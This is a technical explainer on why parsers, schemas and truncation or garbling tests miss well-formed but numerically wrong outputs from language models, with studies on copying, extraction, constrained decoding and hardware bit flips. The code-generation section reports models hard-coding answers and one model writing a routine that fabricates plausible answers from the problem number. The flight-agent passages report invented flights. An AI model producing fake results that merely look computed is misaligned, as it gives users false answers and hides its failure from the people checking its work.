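# Detecting well-formed but numerically wrong outputs from language models and code generators

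## Valid form and correct value

Much of the text that language models produce goes straight into other software without a person reading it. A company may have a model copy supplier invoices into a database, or write the program that computes the tax on them. The receiving software needs the text in an exact form, so developers check the form. These checks are reliable and easy to run, but they don't test whether the numbers are correct. A record with one wrong figure still loads normally, and a program with the wrong tax rate still runs and prints a result.

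A *well-formed output* is text that parses and satisfies its schema, or a program that compiles and runs without an error. A *value error* is a wrong number in a well-formed output. Finding value errors is a separate problem from finding malformed outputs.

### One invoice and four damaged copies

Suppose a model has read a paper invoice and returned it as JSON, a plain-text data format that pairs names with values inside braces:

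```json
{
  "lines": [
    {"quantity": 12, "unit_price": 4.50},
    {"quantity": 3,  "unit_price": 19.90},
    {"quantity": 7,  "unit_price": 2.25}
  ],
  "subtotal": 129.45,
  "tax_rate": 0.20,
  "tax": 25.89,
  "total": 155.34
}
```

Every figure in this example is correct. The three line amounts, 54.00, 59.70 and 15.75, add up to 129.45, and 20% tax of 25.89 brings the total to 155.34. The table shows four copies with errors introduced and how far each one gets through the checks.

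| Copy | Damage | Parses? | Fits the schema? | Values right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The text stops after the tax field | no | not reached | not reached |
| B | Characters out of order, as in `"tot:al" 1}55.34` | no | not reached | not reached |
| C | The total reads 153.54 | yes | yes | no |
| D | The first quantity reads 21, and the subtotal (169.95), tax (33.99) and total (203.94) follow from it | yes | yes | no |

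The first check is the parser, the routine that turns text into data a program can use. It rejects copy A because the opening brace is never closed and copy B because the punctuation is out of place, and it needs no information about invoices or tax to do so. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), a survey of how testers decide whether a program has behaved correctly, classes such checks as implicit, meaning that they rely on general knowledge, such as the fact that a crash is nearly always a fault, and work on almost any program. Context still matters a little. Google's *Structured outputs*, a documentation page for its Gemini models, describes streamed responses as pieces of valid partial JSON, so text that looks just like copy A is normal until the stream ends.

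The second gate is the schema, which describes the fields a record must have and the type of each. JSON Schema accepts 42 as a number but rejects "42" in quotation marks. The schema would also reject an invoice with no total. Copies C and D pass because 153.54 and 21 are valid numbers. *Understanding JSON Schema* (Droettboom, 2023) explains that a schema is data and cannot contain arbitrary code, so it cannot express some relations between fields. Droettboom therefore expects a validator for any sufficiently complex format to have a structural phase and then a semantic one, with the semantic phase probably written in a general-purpose programming language. Checking that the total equals the subtotal plus the tax belongs in the semantic phase. A schema can limit a single number, and a maximum of 200 on the total would stop copy D, but it would also reject every correct invoice above 200.

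Some vendors enforce a schema during generation. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announces responses that "guarantee adherence to a specific schema", which is a promise about form. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested schema enforcement on three models filling in records from 115 meeting transcripts. With enforcement on, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 86.0% to 95.6% on form and from 23.7% to 27.0% on correct field values. Most of the gain in correct values comes from the gain in form, because the benchmark gives zero for every value in an output that fails on form. Dividing the value score by the form score gives roughly 28% with or without enforcement. GPT-5.4 got worse on both measures with enforcement on. The test is small, but nothing in it suggests that enforcing a schema makes the numbers more accurate.

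The third gate is the value, and both remaining copies fail it. Copy C has an *isolated error*, a wrong value that is inconsistent with the rest of the output, because 129.45 and 25.89 do not add up to 153.54. It is also a *single-value error*, since exactly one number in the record is wrong. Copy D has a *consistent error*, a wrong value carried through everything derived from it. One misread quantity has produced four wrong numbers that agree with each other. Checking the arithmetic is therefore enough to reject copy C but not copy D, whose error can only be found by consulting the paper invoice, or some other record of what the supplier delivered, which shows that the quantity was 12.

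The distinction depends on the rest of the record as well as on the error. If the model had written 21 and left the other figures unchanged, the same misreading would be an isolated error. Copy C's 153.54 would not contradict anything if the record contained only a total.

Singh and colleagues apply these same checks to model outputs in the same order. In one of their examples, a meeting transcript gave a product's target market as people aged 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35", which had valid form because the field accepts any string. In their main results, the best of 21 models matched 83.0% of field values on ordinary text, while nearly all outputs had valid form. The remaining 17.0% is not a rate of value errors in the sense used here, because the scoring covers names and phrases as well as numbers and marks down harmless rewordings.

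### The oracle problem

To judge copies C and D, a checker needs something to compare them with. An *oracle* is a source of the correct value, or a procedure that decides whether a value is correct. For the invoice it could be the paper original or a bookkeeper who has seen the goods arrive. A *detector* is any check that accepts or rejects an output, whatever it rests on: a parser, a schema, a test suite, an arithmetic rule, a second language model, a person. Every procedure for deciding correctness can serve as a detector, but most detectors are poor guides to correctness. (The software-testing literature is looser here. Barr and colleagues use "test oracle" for any procedure that accepts or rejects a program's behaviour, a crash monitor included.)

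Software testing researchers have long faced the problem of where the oracle should come from. They have spent decades on ways to generate test inputs automatically, but Barr and colleagues point out that this progress does not settle whether the program's answer to a generated input is right. Barr and colleagues define a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. The extreme case is what Weyuker called non-testable programs, which people write to find answers they do not already have. Deciding whether such a program's output is right can be as hard as producing it.

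Copy C is much easier to reject than copy D. Rejecting C takes one addition, but rejecting D requires reading the quantity on the paper again, which is the job the company gave the model. If a clerk has to do that for every line of every invoice, the company saves very little by using the model.

Testers have several partial solutions. They can write a formal specification and compare the output with it, or derive the expected result from another source, such as an earlier version of the program or a second program that another team wrote independently. When automated oracles fall short, they can ask a person, whom Barr and colleagues describe as the final source of expected results. But people make mistakes too. The survey cites an experiment in which people judged rules that a tool had inferred from Java programs and misclassified half of the incorrect ones. Reference answers can also be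 wrong. For the text part of their benchmark, Singh and colleagues had people write the correct records and a model cross-check them, but still estimated from five samples of 100 records that about 3% contained an error. A checker that compares outputs with such references will sometimes reject a right value and accept a wrong one.

### Measuring a detector

Two rates describe how well a detector works:

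- The *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the detector rejects. It always refers to a named type of error.
- The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that the detector rejects.

The detection rate and the false alarm rate correspond to two definitions in Barr and colleagues. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, which means it detects 100% of errors of every type. It is *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct, which means its false alarm rate is zero. In general, no test oracle achieves both. A parser with a sensible schema is complete for invoices but very far from sound. Adding the ceiling of 200 on the total makes it somewhat less complete and adds almost no soundness.

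Even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections, because correct outputs usually far outnumber wrong ones. If 100 of 10,000 invoices are wrong, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate rejects 90 wrong invoices and 495 correct ones. A clerk who reviews the rejections finds a real error in about one of every six or seven, and may well stop looking carefully.

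A report of a detection rate has to specify the error types tested, because the rate can range from 0% to 100% depending on them. A *fault model* is the list of error types that a test inserts, with their frequencies. If a team tests a parser and a schema on the four damaged invoices, the detection rate is 100% when the fault model contains only copies like A and B, and zero when it contains only copies like C and D. An equal mixture gives 50%, which reflects the mixture and has little to do with the detector. A *truncation test*, which cuts off part of an output, uses only errors like A. A *garbling test*, which scrambles characters or tokens (the pieces of text a model works with), uses mostly errors like B. The detection rate for value errors is therefore still unknown after a high score on either test.

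Copies C and D contain *seeded errors*, which someone inserted on purpose, recording where each error is and what the true value should be. A *natural error* is one the model made in ordinary use. A detection rate is easy to compute for seeded errors because the tester already has the oracle. How well that rate applies to natural errors depends on how closely the two kinds resemble each other. The 153.54 in copy C is at least a plausible slip. It is a *near-miss value*, a wrong number close to the right one in size or digits, and a reader skimming the record could easily take it for 155.34.

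### Where a wrong number can sit

A wrong number can appear in prose as well as in a data field. A model that summarises the invoice may write "The invoice comes to 153.54, including 20% tax." The parser and the schema cannot catch an error in that sentence, because nearly any string of words is acceptable prose. A checker must first find the number and work out what it refers to. Data fields can also contain prose. In a recipe example from Google's documentation, the schema declares each quantity and each cooking step as a string. "2 and 1/4 cups" of flour and an oven temperature of 375°F therefore reach the database as text, and a schema check would also accept 4 and 1/4 cups or 275°F.

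A third place is a constant in program code. A code generator, asked for a function that computes invoice totals, might return this:

```python
TAX_RATE = 0.21

def total(lines):
    subtotal = sum(q * p for q, p in lines)
    return round(subtotal * (1 + TAX_RATE), 2)
```

The program runs and gives 156.63 for the example invoice. One wrong digit in the tax rate overcharges the customer by one per cent of the subtotal on every invoice until somebody notices. A wrong constant does more damage than a wrong data field because it affects every result that depends on it, not just one record. But the constant is visible in the code, so a reviewer can check it against the correct tax rate.

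That does not work for the fourth place, the result that a program computes, because the code may contain no wrong number. For example, the rate could be back at 0.20 but the expression inside `sum` could have braces around it, as in `sum({q * p for q, p in lines})`. In Python, these braces make a set, which keeps only one copy of equal values. The example invoice still comes to 155.34 because its three line amounts all differ, but an invoice with two equal line amounts loses one of them without warning. This is a *near-miss program*, an incorrect program that passes most or all of its tests. The wrong number appears only when the program runs, and only for some inputs.

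A check on such a program has to look at its results, but even then it can be too weak to catch an error. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) uses the example of a function that should return the largest element of a list. A full *post-condition*, a formal statement of what the result must satisfy, requires the result to be in the list and at least as large as every other element. A partial one might require only that the result be in the list. Given the invoice's three unit prices, a faulty version that picks the smallest element returns 2.25 instead of 19.90, and still satisfies the partial post-condition.

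Partial checks are popular because they are easy to write. Prasetya and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which small language models wrote partial post-conditions, such as a permitted range for the result, and 99% of them were valid. Full checks are harder to write. When Prasetya and colleagues asked 24 models to turn plain-language descriptions of 40 programming tasks into full conditions on inputs and results, no model got all 40 right. Some of the wrong answers looked correct until the researchers added automatically generated tests to their own.

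## How one wrong value gets into an output

A language model writes numbers the same way it writes words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the surrounding software picks one, and the model continues from the text so far, including that token. The model therefore produces a number like 155.34 a few characters at a time instead of copying it as a unit, as a database copies a field. If one of those pieces is wrong, the text around it still looks normal.

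A model can cause a wrong value when it copies a number, calculates one, fills a field for which it has no number, or writes code that will produce numbers later. Faulty hardware can also flip a bit in a number the model wrote correctly, but the errors below can occur on working hardware.

### Copying from a list or table

To copy the quantity 12 from the example invoice, a model has to find the right cell and then reproduce its contents. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) calls failures to find and cite the right cell "data referencing errors". For example, a model may confuse two columns or skip a row. Models can easily make these errors because many rows and columns in a table look alike, and smaller models are especially prone to them. When this happens, the model often copies a number from the wrong cell, such as the 3 on the invoice's second line.

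A model can also find the right cell but write a wrong digit. Spelling and grammar make a wrong letter in "invoice" very unlikely, but 21 is about as plausible a quantity as 12, and the neighbouring digits don't help the model choose the right one.

Such a slip affects only one value if the model copies the subtotal, tax and total from the paper. If the paper has no totals and the model calculates them from its own output, it multiplies 21 by 4.50 and produces copy D.

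In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open models lists of 100, 300 or 500 decimals, such as 56745205.12641613782888039275, and asked for Python code that assigned each one to its own variable. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (236 billion), and none is a frontier model today. They copied the whole list exactly in 909 of 2,200 runs with 100 numbers, and in none of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500.

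A small, constant error rate would not produce such a sharp drop. If a model copies each number correctly with probability q, independently of the others, a list of N numbers has probability q^N of being perfect. The best model in the test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, made no mistakes in about 200 runs of 100 numbers, so its q on short lists must be very close to 1. If q were 0.9999, 97% of its lists of 300 should have been perfect, but none were. Haque and colleagues conclude that q falls as the list gets longer.

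Haque and colleagues' test is weaker evidence about changed digits. It only checks whether each exact string appears somewhere in the code, so it doesn't distinguish between omitted, rounded and mistyped numbers. With 500 numbers, the most complete run contained 271 of them, which looks more like a limit on output length than like mistyping, and more than half of the runs contained none. Haque and colleagues did not analyse the raw outputs, so they can't say how many numbers had a wrong digit. Omissions also matter, because a program that is missing half its list can still run and print a wrong sum.

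### Copying in a flight-search agent

Hoang's 2026 ICML workshop paper, *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, measured errors in individual fields more directly. Hoang gave a production travel agent, which the abstract doesn't identify further, correct lists of flights and asked it only to present them. In 150 of 200 trials, the model wrote out the list itself as a Markdown table, as JSON or as JSON with an enforced schema. It corrupted 11–13% of the cells by the paper's measure, and the three formats scored almost the same on average. In the other 50 trials, the software sent the data to the user without passing it through the model, and every cell was correct.

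That 11–13% includes abbreviated names and missing rows, and the scoring gives a whole table zero if its row count is wrong, so the figure is not a rate of wrong numbers.

A follow-up, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026), separates the failures better by comparing two versions of an agent that searches for flights payable with award points. The deployed version keeps the search results outside the model, which only translates a request such as "only afternoon departures" into filter settings. In the other version, which Hoang built for comparison, the model receives the whole table of results and writes it out again after each request. All the copying errors come from this second version, which ran mainly on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

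That version corrupted a flight identifier in an otherwise real set of rows in 25 of the 943 turns where it had data and wrote out a table. In one case BR62 became BR68, which looks just as much like a flight number. Some of the errors were a single garbled code, and in others the model dropped or recombined the legs of a connecting trip. The errors were concentrated in large tables, and counting the rows would not catch them.

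Missing rows were a bigger problem. Hoang audited 99 failed turns from one experiment and found that in 96 of them the rows were real but the set of rows was wrong. Once, the model showed 55 of 74 flights as if the list were complete. Even if every number in that table was right, a user who counted the flights or looked for the cheapest could get a wrong answer. When next asked for afternoon departures, the model returned 45 rows instead of the correct 11 because it was working from its own shortened table.

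Errors rose sharply with the length of the table. When Hoang supplied only the first 5 rows of a search result, the comparison version was fully correct in 15 of 18 runs, but with the first 100 rows it was correct in only 1 of 18. The deployed version was correct every time. Stronger models handled longer tables. GPT-4o-mini failed at fewer than 10 rows, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still got half its runs right at 198. Hoang works for the company that runs the agent, and the tests cover one kind of data, so the row counts may not apply to invoices. Keeping data out of the model probably helps with invoices too, because the model doesn't have to copy the numbers.

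### Extracting values from messier sources

Flight results reach the model as clean records, but most documents do not. Singh and colleagues designed the Structured Output Benchmark to compare the same models on different kinds of source. Each test item contains a source text, a question, a schema and a correct answer in JSON. The sources are Wikipedia passages, scanned or complex PDFs, and meeting transcripts. The models receive all of them as text, so the benchmark tests extraction, not image reading or speech recognition.

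The main score is the share of fields in the correct answer that the model's output matches exactly. The table gives the best of 21 models for each source (20 for meetings).

| Source | Records | Average length in tokens | Best model | Outputs with valid form | Field values matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 5,000 | 919 | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| PDF documents | 209 | 527 | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% |
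| Meeting transcripts | 115 | 7,373 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% |

Outputs from the PDF documents were the best formed, but a much lower share of their values was correct than for the Wikipedia text. A team that monitored only form would therefore conclude that the documents were the easier source. Length can't explain the difference, because the documents were shorter. Their schemas were more complex, with 88% in the hardest class, compared with 61% for Wikipedia.

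Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which compares lists position by position. A model that skips the first item can lose credit for every later item, even if it copied them all correctly. Questions about meetings also ask for details such as decisions and deadlines, which leave more room for harmless rewordings, such as "First of December" for "December 1st". Some lost credit reflects real errors, as when a model replaced a processing time of "around 30 minutes" with "A bit more than real time".

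Two features of the test also affect how far its scores apply elsewhere. Singh and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever the provider allowed it, so models that reason before answering might do better. The meeting transcripts were clean and made by people, whereas automatic speech recognition would add mistakes. The researchers' e-mail addresses share a name with one of the ranked models, Interfaze-Beta, although it did not lead on any source.

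### Editing the same document repeatedly

A model that edits a document often writes the whole text out again, including the parts that should stay the same, so each edit is another chance to change a number. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with pairs of edits that cancel out. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per expense category, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers need no reference answer for the edit itself.

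The experiment covered 19 models and documents from 52 fields of work, with ten such round trips (20 edits) per document. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended with an average score of 80.9%, Claude 4.6 Opus with 73.1% and GPT 5.4 with 71.5%. The average loss was about 25% for these three models, which were the best, and about 50% across all 19. But 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code without loss.

The score covers structure and wording as well as numbers, so a loss of 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of the numbers are wrong. A recipe in which 200 g of butter has become 800 g still loses a lot of points.

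Weaker models lost points mainly by deleting content, while frontier models lost them mostly because content was still present but wrong. Comparing the number of ledger entries before and after an edit would catch many deletions but not an altered amount. A better model may therefore make fewer errors, but a larger share of them may require value checks to find.

Laban and colleagues also found that the damage was uneven. About 80% of it came from single round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points, while the other round trips were close to perfect. Finding no errors in the first few edits is therefore weak evidence that the next ten will be correct. Letting four GPT models use file and code tools did not help. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%, although the tools were basic and better ones might have helped.

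### Calculating

Some of the difficulty models have with arithmetic comes from tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Some tokenizers group digits from the left, up to three at a time, so the invoice's subtotal of 12945 cents becomes 129 and 45, and its tax of 2589 cents becomes 258 and 9. The 129 is in hundreds of cents and the 258 is in tens, so they can't be added directly. Other tokenizers give each digit its own token, which avoids this particular problem.

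Carrying is difficult with either method. A person adding on paper works from right to left, but a model that writes the total directly has to start at the left. To write the 155 in 155.34, it must already have worked out that 0.45 and 0.89 add up to more than 1. If it misses that carry, it writes 154.34, which has the right number of digits, the right cents and a believable size. Haque and colleagues cite evidence that some models represent numbers digit by digit internally, which may help explain why errors often affect single digits rather than scattering smoothly around the right value.

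Scores such as those of Laban and colleagues combine arithmetic errors with every other kind of damage, so they can't show how often current models drop a carry. Even simple counts can disagree with the data next to them. In some of Hoang's runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a count of 12 flights but listed 11, or gave a count of 19 but listed 18. Hoang treats these as shortened tables, so the count may have been correct. The mismatch alone doesn't show whether the count or the table is wrong.

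If developers give the model a calculator or have it write a program, the model doesn't have to do most of the arithmetic itself. It still has to pass the right numbers to the tool, and often has to copy the result into its answer.

### Filling a required field

A schema can lead a model to write a number when it has no value to report. Many systems enforce schemas through *constrained decoding*. Before each step, the software works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and divides each permitted token's probability by S, the permitted tokens' original total, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

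Suppose a stain covers the first quantity on the invoice, and the model gives 90% probability to `null`, JSON's marker for an absent value, 6% to the digit 1, 3% to the digit 2 and 1% to other digits. If the schema requires a number, the software removes `null`. S is then 0.10, so the probability of the digit 1 rises from 6% to 60% and that of the digit 2 from 3% to 30%. The record ends up with a quantity, and nothing in it shows that the model gave `null` a 90% probability. Allowing `null` in that field makes the right answer available but doesn't guarantee that the model will output it.

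This masking also works one token at a time. A permitted token can lead into a number or phrase that the model would otherwise have given a very low probability, and the software cannot detect this when it permits the token. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues, who found that simple forms of constrained decoding push models towards outputs that are valid but worse in content.

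Hoang recorded a case in which the data was missing. A user asked for flights under 10,800 points, but the search had never run, so the comparison version had no flights to choose from. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned two in valid JSON, BA234 for 10,000 points and VS123 for 9,500. The search results it should have received contained neither flight, and the 27 correct answers all cost 7,500 points. The model then filtered its invented flights over five more turns.

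The schema was only part of the cause, since an empty list would normally satisfy such a schema. The prompt in use at the time also encouraged invention. After Hoang repaired the prompt, the comparison version still invented flights when its searches failed, usually one or two at a time. It did not invent tables when it had real data. In the deployed version, a failed search produced an empty table, which a user could at least notice.

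Pressure towards valid form may also increase errors when the source does contain every value. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models, and GPT-4o for comparison, on 995 synthetic office messages such as sick-leave requests. Each message contained all the information its schema required. The prompting strategies that secured valid structure, especially in weaker models, also increased the number of content errors. Part of this increase may arise because an output that doesn't parse has no values to compare, so its wrong values are counted only when a better strategy makes it parse.

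### Writing code that computes the wrong number

When a program does the arithmetic, the model no longer has to predict the carry, but it still has to choose the right constants, units and formula. The tax rate of 0.21 in the earlier example is a wrong constant. A program with a unit error might treat a parcel's weight in pounds as kilograms and more than double a delivery charge. A formula error can be harder to notice. If a customer has a discount of 10.00 before tax, the example invoice should come to 143.34, but a program that subtracts the 10.00 after tax gives 145.34, a plausible figure. Even with the right formula, scientific solvers can return inaccurate numbers because they approximate.

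A model can also write code that returns a value without computing it. Adikari and Herath (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, asked three inexpensive models, Gemini Flash 3, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to solve 992 problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that each have a single numerical answer. The models had to write one Java method per problem without testing it or inserting known answers. Combining the models with two coding tools and two prompts gave eight configurations and 7,593 methods. All the methods had the required signature, the line that declares a method's name and what it returns, but 2,913 (38.4%) did not compute the value they returned.

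Many of the generated programs contained a fixed number as the answer. Adikari and Herath compared 1,843 of these numbers with the published answers and found that 92 were correct. For the first 100 problems, 44.3% were correct, compared with only 0.1% from problem 401 onwards. The first 100 problems have been widely discussed online, so the models had probably memorised many of their answers.

In one configuration, GPT-5.4 mini wrote a routine that calculated each answer from the problem's number, without using the problem's text. It multiplied the number by 97, added 13, and scrambled the result in a short loop. All 792 methods that used the routine gave wrong answers. A search for hard-coded answers would miss these because the program calculates each value, and a search for repeated answers would miss them because they all differ. The program never crashed. Adikari and Herath found only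 two signs that something was wrong: the methods ran about a thousand times faster than real attempts, and none of the answers were correct.

The task resembles a required field in that every method had to return an answer, and the prompt gave the models no way to report that a problem was too hard. Adikari and Herath suggest that the models might behave very differently if the prompt gave them that option. They ran each configuration only once, so they can't tell how often GPT-5.4 mini would write such a routine in repeated tests.

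Just over half of all wrong answers in the study, 3,220, came from methods that made a real attempt at the calculation rather than from typed-in values or invented routines. These methods returned 3,991 answers, of which 771, or 19.3%, were correct. The share of correct answers ranged from 7.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in one configuration to 90.6% for GPT-5.4 mini in another, where it attempted only 128 problems, all among the first 200. Project Euler's later problems are very hard, and a developer would normally let the model run and correct its code, so ordinary business software should have a much lower error rate.

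## Why truncation and garbling tests miss wrong values

Misread digits, invented prices and hard-coded answers leave an output's format intact, so truncation and garbling tests contain almost none of them. Counting the possible errors in the example invoice shows how much a parser's detection rate can differ between cut-off outputs and outputs with wrong digits.

### Cutting the invoice short and changing its digits

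The parser rejected copy A because its opening brace was never closed. A cut anywhere in a JSON object has the same result, because it removes the last character, which is the only brace that closes the first one. Braces inside quotation marks are text, so they can't close the object.

The example invoice has 223 characters, counting spaces and line breaks, so it can be truncated in 222 ways that leave some text, and the parser rejects all of them.

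Replacing a digit with a different nonzero digit, however, always leaves a valid number. JSON accepts any digits in a number except an unnecessary zero at the front, as in 0155.34, and a nonzero replacement never creates one. Of the invoice's 31 digits, the 27 nonzero ones have 8 nonzero replacements each and the four zeros have 9 each, which makes 252 possible errors. Each error puts a wrong number in the record, but the parser accepts all of them, and so does a schema that checks only field names and types.

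The same parser therefore detects 100% of truncations and 0% of changed digits. If a developer adds a routine that redoes the invoice's arithmetic to the cent, the system will reject all 252 changes, because each one makes at least one of the calculations wrong. Its detection rate for changed digits rises from 0% to 100%, but its score on a truncation test stays at 100%.

Garbling tests occasionally produce a wrong number by chance. Suppose a test picks one character of the invoice at random and replaces it with one of the other 94 printable ASCII characters. Of the invoice's 223 characters, 31 are digits, and 9 of the 94 possible replacements for a digit are also digits, so the test turns one digit into another about once in 75 trials. A test that scrambles many characters at once will almost always also cause an error that the parser can detect.

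A garbling score below 100% doesn't show whether the checks catch wrong numbers. Scrambled letters in a free-text field pass the parser and the schema, so the missed cases may all be nonsense words.

### Why more trials do not help

When a test contains several types of error, its overall score is a weighted average. Let w_c be the share of the test's errors that belong to type c, and let d_c be the detection rate for that type. The overall detection rate R is

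R = Σ w_c d_c

where Σ means adding up over all the types. The formula follows from counting. If a test has N errors, of which n_c are of type c, and the detector rejects x_c of those, then w_c is n_c/N and d_c is x_c/n_c. Their product is x_c/N, and adding up these products gives all the rejections divided by all the errors.

If value errors make up 30% of a test, raising their detection rate by 10 percentage points raises R by 3 points. If the test contains no value errors, R is the same whether the detector can catch all such errors or none.

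Repeating a truncation test doesn't show how well a detector catches wrong values. If a detector rejects 3,000 out of 3,000 randomly cut outputs, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 0.1% of such outputs. Another 3,000 rejections would lower that limit to about 0.05%, but the detection rate for value errors could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

Some reviewers who are careful enough to notice a missing ending may also notice an odd total, but this is an extra assumption, and testing it requires measuring both abilities. It is false for the parser, which can detect a missing ending but not an odd total.

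The table compares three detectors that reject every truncated and every garbled output but differ in how many value errors they catch. The first test has 50 truncated and 50 garbled outputs. The second adds 50 value errors. The last column is based on the assumption that 90% of errors in ordinary use are value errors, 5% are truncations and 5% are garbled outputs.

| Detection rate for value errors | Score on 50 truncated and 50 garbled | Score after adding 50 value errors | Share of errors caught in ordinary use |
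|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 66.7% | 10% |
| 40% | 100% | 80.0% | 46% |
| 90% | 100% | 96.7% | 91% |

All three detectors get a perfect score on the first test. The second test gives them different scores, but its overall score can still be misleading. A detector that never catches a wrong number scores 66.7%, even though it would catch only one error in ten in ordinary use. A tester can also raise the middle detector's score from 80% to 97.4%, without improving the detector, by adding 1,000 truncated outputs to the second test.

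The remedy is to report the detection rate and number of trials separately for each error type. Anyone who knows the mix of errors in their own system can then calculate R for it. The number of trials matters because it determines how precise each rate is. The middle detector's 40% comes from 20 rejections in 50 trials, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 28% to 54%, and only testing more value errors would narrow it.

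Hardware researchers use the same kind of sum. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied faults in GPUs, the processors that run most language models. They measured how often a fault in each type of GPU instruction changed a model's output or crashed the run, then weighted these rates by how often the model used each type. The resulting estimates followed the same pattern across models as direct tests, but tended to be too high, by up to 29.3%.

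Chai and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to instructions that depend on one another. The formula is exact when the shares and the rates come from the same trials. When a tester applies rates from one test to a different mix of errors, the result is an estimate, because errors of the same type may be harder to catch in the new setting.

### What flipped bits do to a model's output

The 90% in the example is an assumption, but some hardware experiments have measured how often one kind of fault produces scrambled text and how often it produces a fluent wrong answer. In these experiments, researchers flip bits, the ones and zeros in which a computer stores numbers, while a model is running. Radiation or an unstable voltage can also flip bits in real hardware.

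The largest of these studies, *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025), injected over 13 million faults into small open models. It simulated two kinds of hardware fault. A computational fault flipped one or two bits in a value the model was calculating. A memory fault flipped two bits in one of the model's weights, the stored numbers it learned in training. The study left out single-bit memory faults because the error-correcting memory in modern GPUs repairs them.

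Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B, on grade-school mathematics problems into two types. Distorted outputs contained repeated or meaningless tokens, while subtly wrong outputs read normally but contained incorrect information. Memory faults distorted 13.28% of outputs, and computational faults distorted 0.89–1.21%. These figures seem to be for Qwen2.5-7B, since Falcon3-7B produced distorted text less than 0.1% of the time under computational faults. Most failures were subtly wrong in every setting except Qwen2.5-7B under memory faults.

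Bit flips usually distorted the output only when they changed a number by an extreme amount. The models stored numbers in a 16-bit format with separate bits for sign, scale and digits. Flipping the top scale bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. Flips in the two highest bits caused most of the distorted outputs, and flips confined to the digit bits caused none. Flips in many other positions could still cause a subtly wrong answer.

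This split is weaker evidence than one might expect from a study of this size. Sun and colleagues counted any answer that differed from the reference as a failure, so the subtly wrong group can include mistakes the model would have made without any fault. Under memory faults, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 13.09% relative to its normal level, about as much as the distorted outputs alone would cause. The flipped bits may therefore have caused few of its subtly wrong answers in that setting.

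Yamamoto and Matsuura avoided this problem by comparing each output with the same model's output before the flip. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), they found that when a flip turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer kept the required format every time on three of four tasks, and in 356 of 659 cases on the fourth, a multiple-choice test. In their earlier experiment, *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), flips made the text incoherent in 176 of 2,400 trials, had no effect in 325, and changed at least one response but left the text mostly coherent in 1,899. Checks for repetition or improbable text catch only the incoherent cases, although many of the changed responses may still have been correct.

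#### Severe faults are easier to see

The mix of coherent and garbled failures also depends on the share of bits that hardware errors flip. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped between one bit in a trillion and one in ten thousand in models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. On competition mathematics, the failures at the lowest rates were mostly coherent answers with faulty reasoning. At higher rates, some answers switched language or stopped early, and at the highest rates most were garbled. On programming tasks, most failures were coherent but wrong programs up to a rate of about one bit in a billion, and beyond that every failure was garbled.

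Some of the coherent failures at the lowest rates are probably ordinary mistakes that bit flips didn't cause. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has about 112 billion bits, so at one flip per trillion bits most runs would contain no flipped bits. This doesn't affect the shift towards garbled text at higher rates.

Chai and colleagues saw a similar shift towards visible failures. When they raised the number of faults per run from one to eight, the share of runs that crashed or produced a changed output rose from 21.7% to 85.6%. Crashes rose much faster than changed outputs, possibly because many runs crashed before they could finish with a wrong output. These rates are not comparable with those of Sun and colleagues, because Chai and colleagues counted any changed token as an error, even if the answer was still right.

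A garbling test therefore imitates the damage from severe faults, which is the easiest to notice. These experiments can't show what proportion of errors unrelated to hardware, such as copying from the wrong row, produce garbled rather than well-formed output, and they used much smaller models than today's leading ones. But they show that even a random physical fault often produces text that a format check would accept.

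#### How one wrong token spreads

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) used a fault-injection tool called LLMFI to trace errors through generation in three open models on 13 tasks. A model continues from its own earlier output, so one wrong token can affect everything after it, much as the misread quantity did in copy D.

On mathematics and programming tasks, the model was less likely to recover from faults in the first few steps than from later ones. On one mathematics problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most of these steps but fell by up to 10% at two. The researchers suspect that the sensitive tokens are often numbers used in the calculation, rather than words like "the", but they did not establish this. A test that scrambles tokens at random is no more likely to hit these few positions than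 any others.

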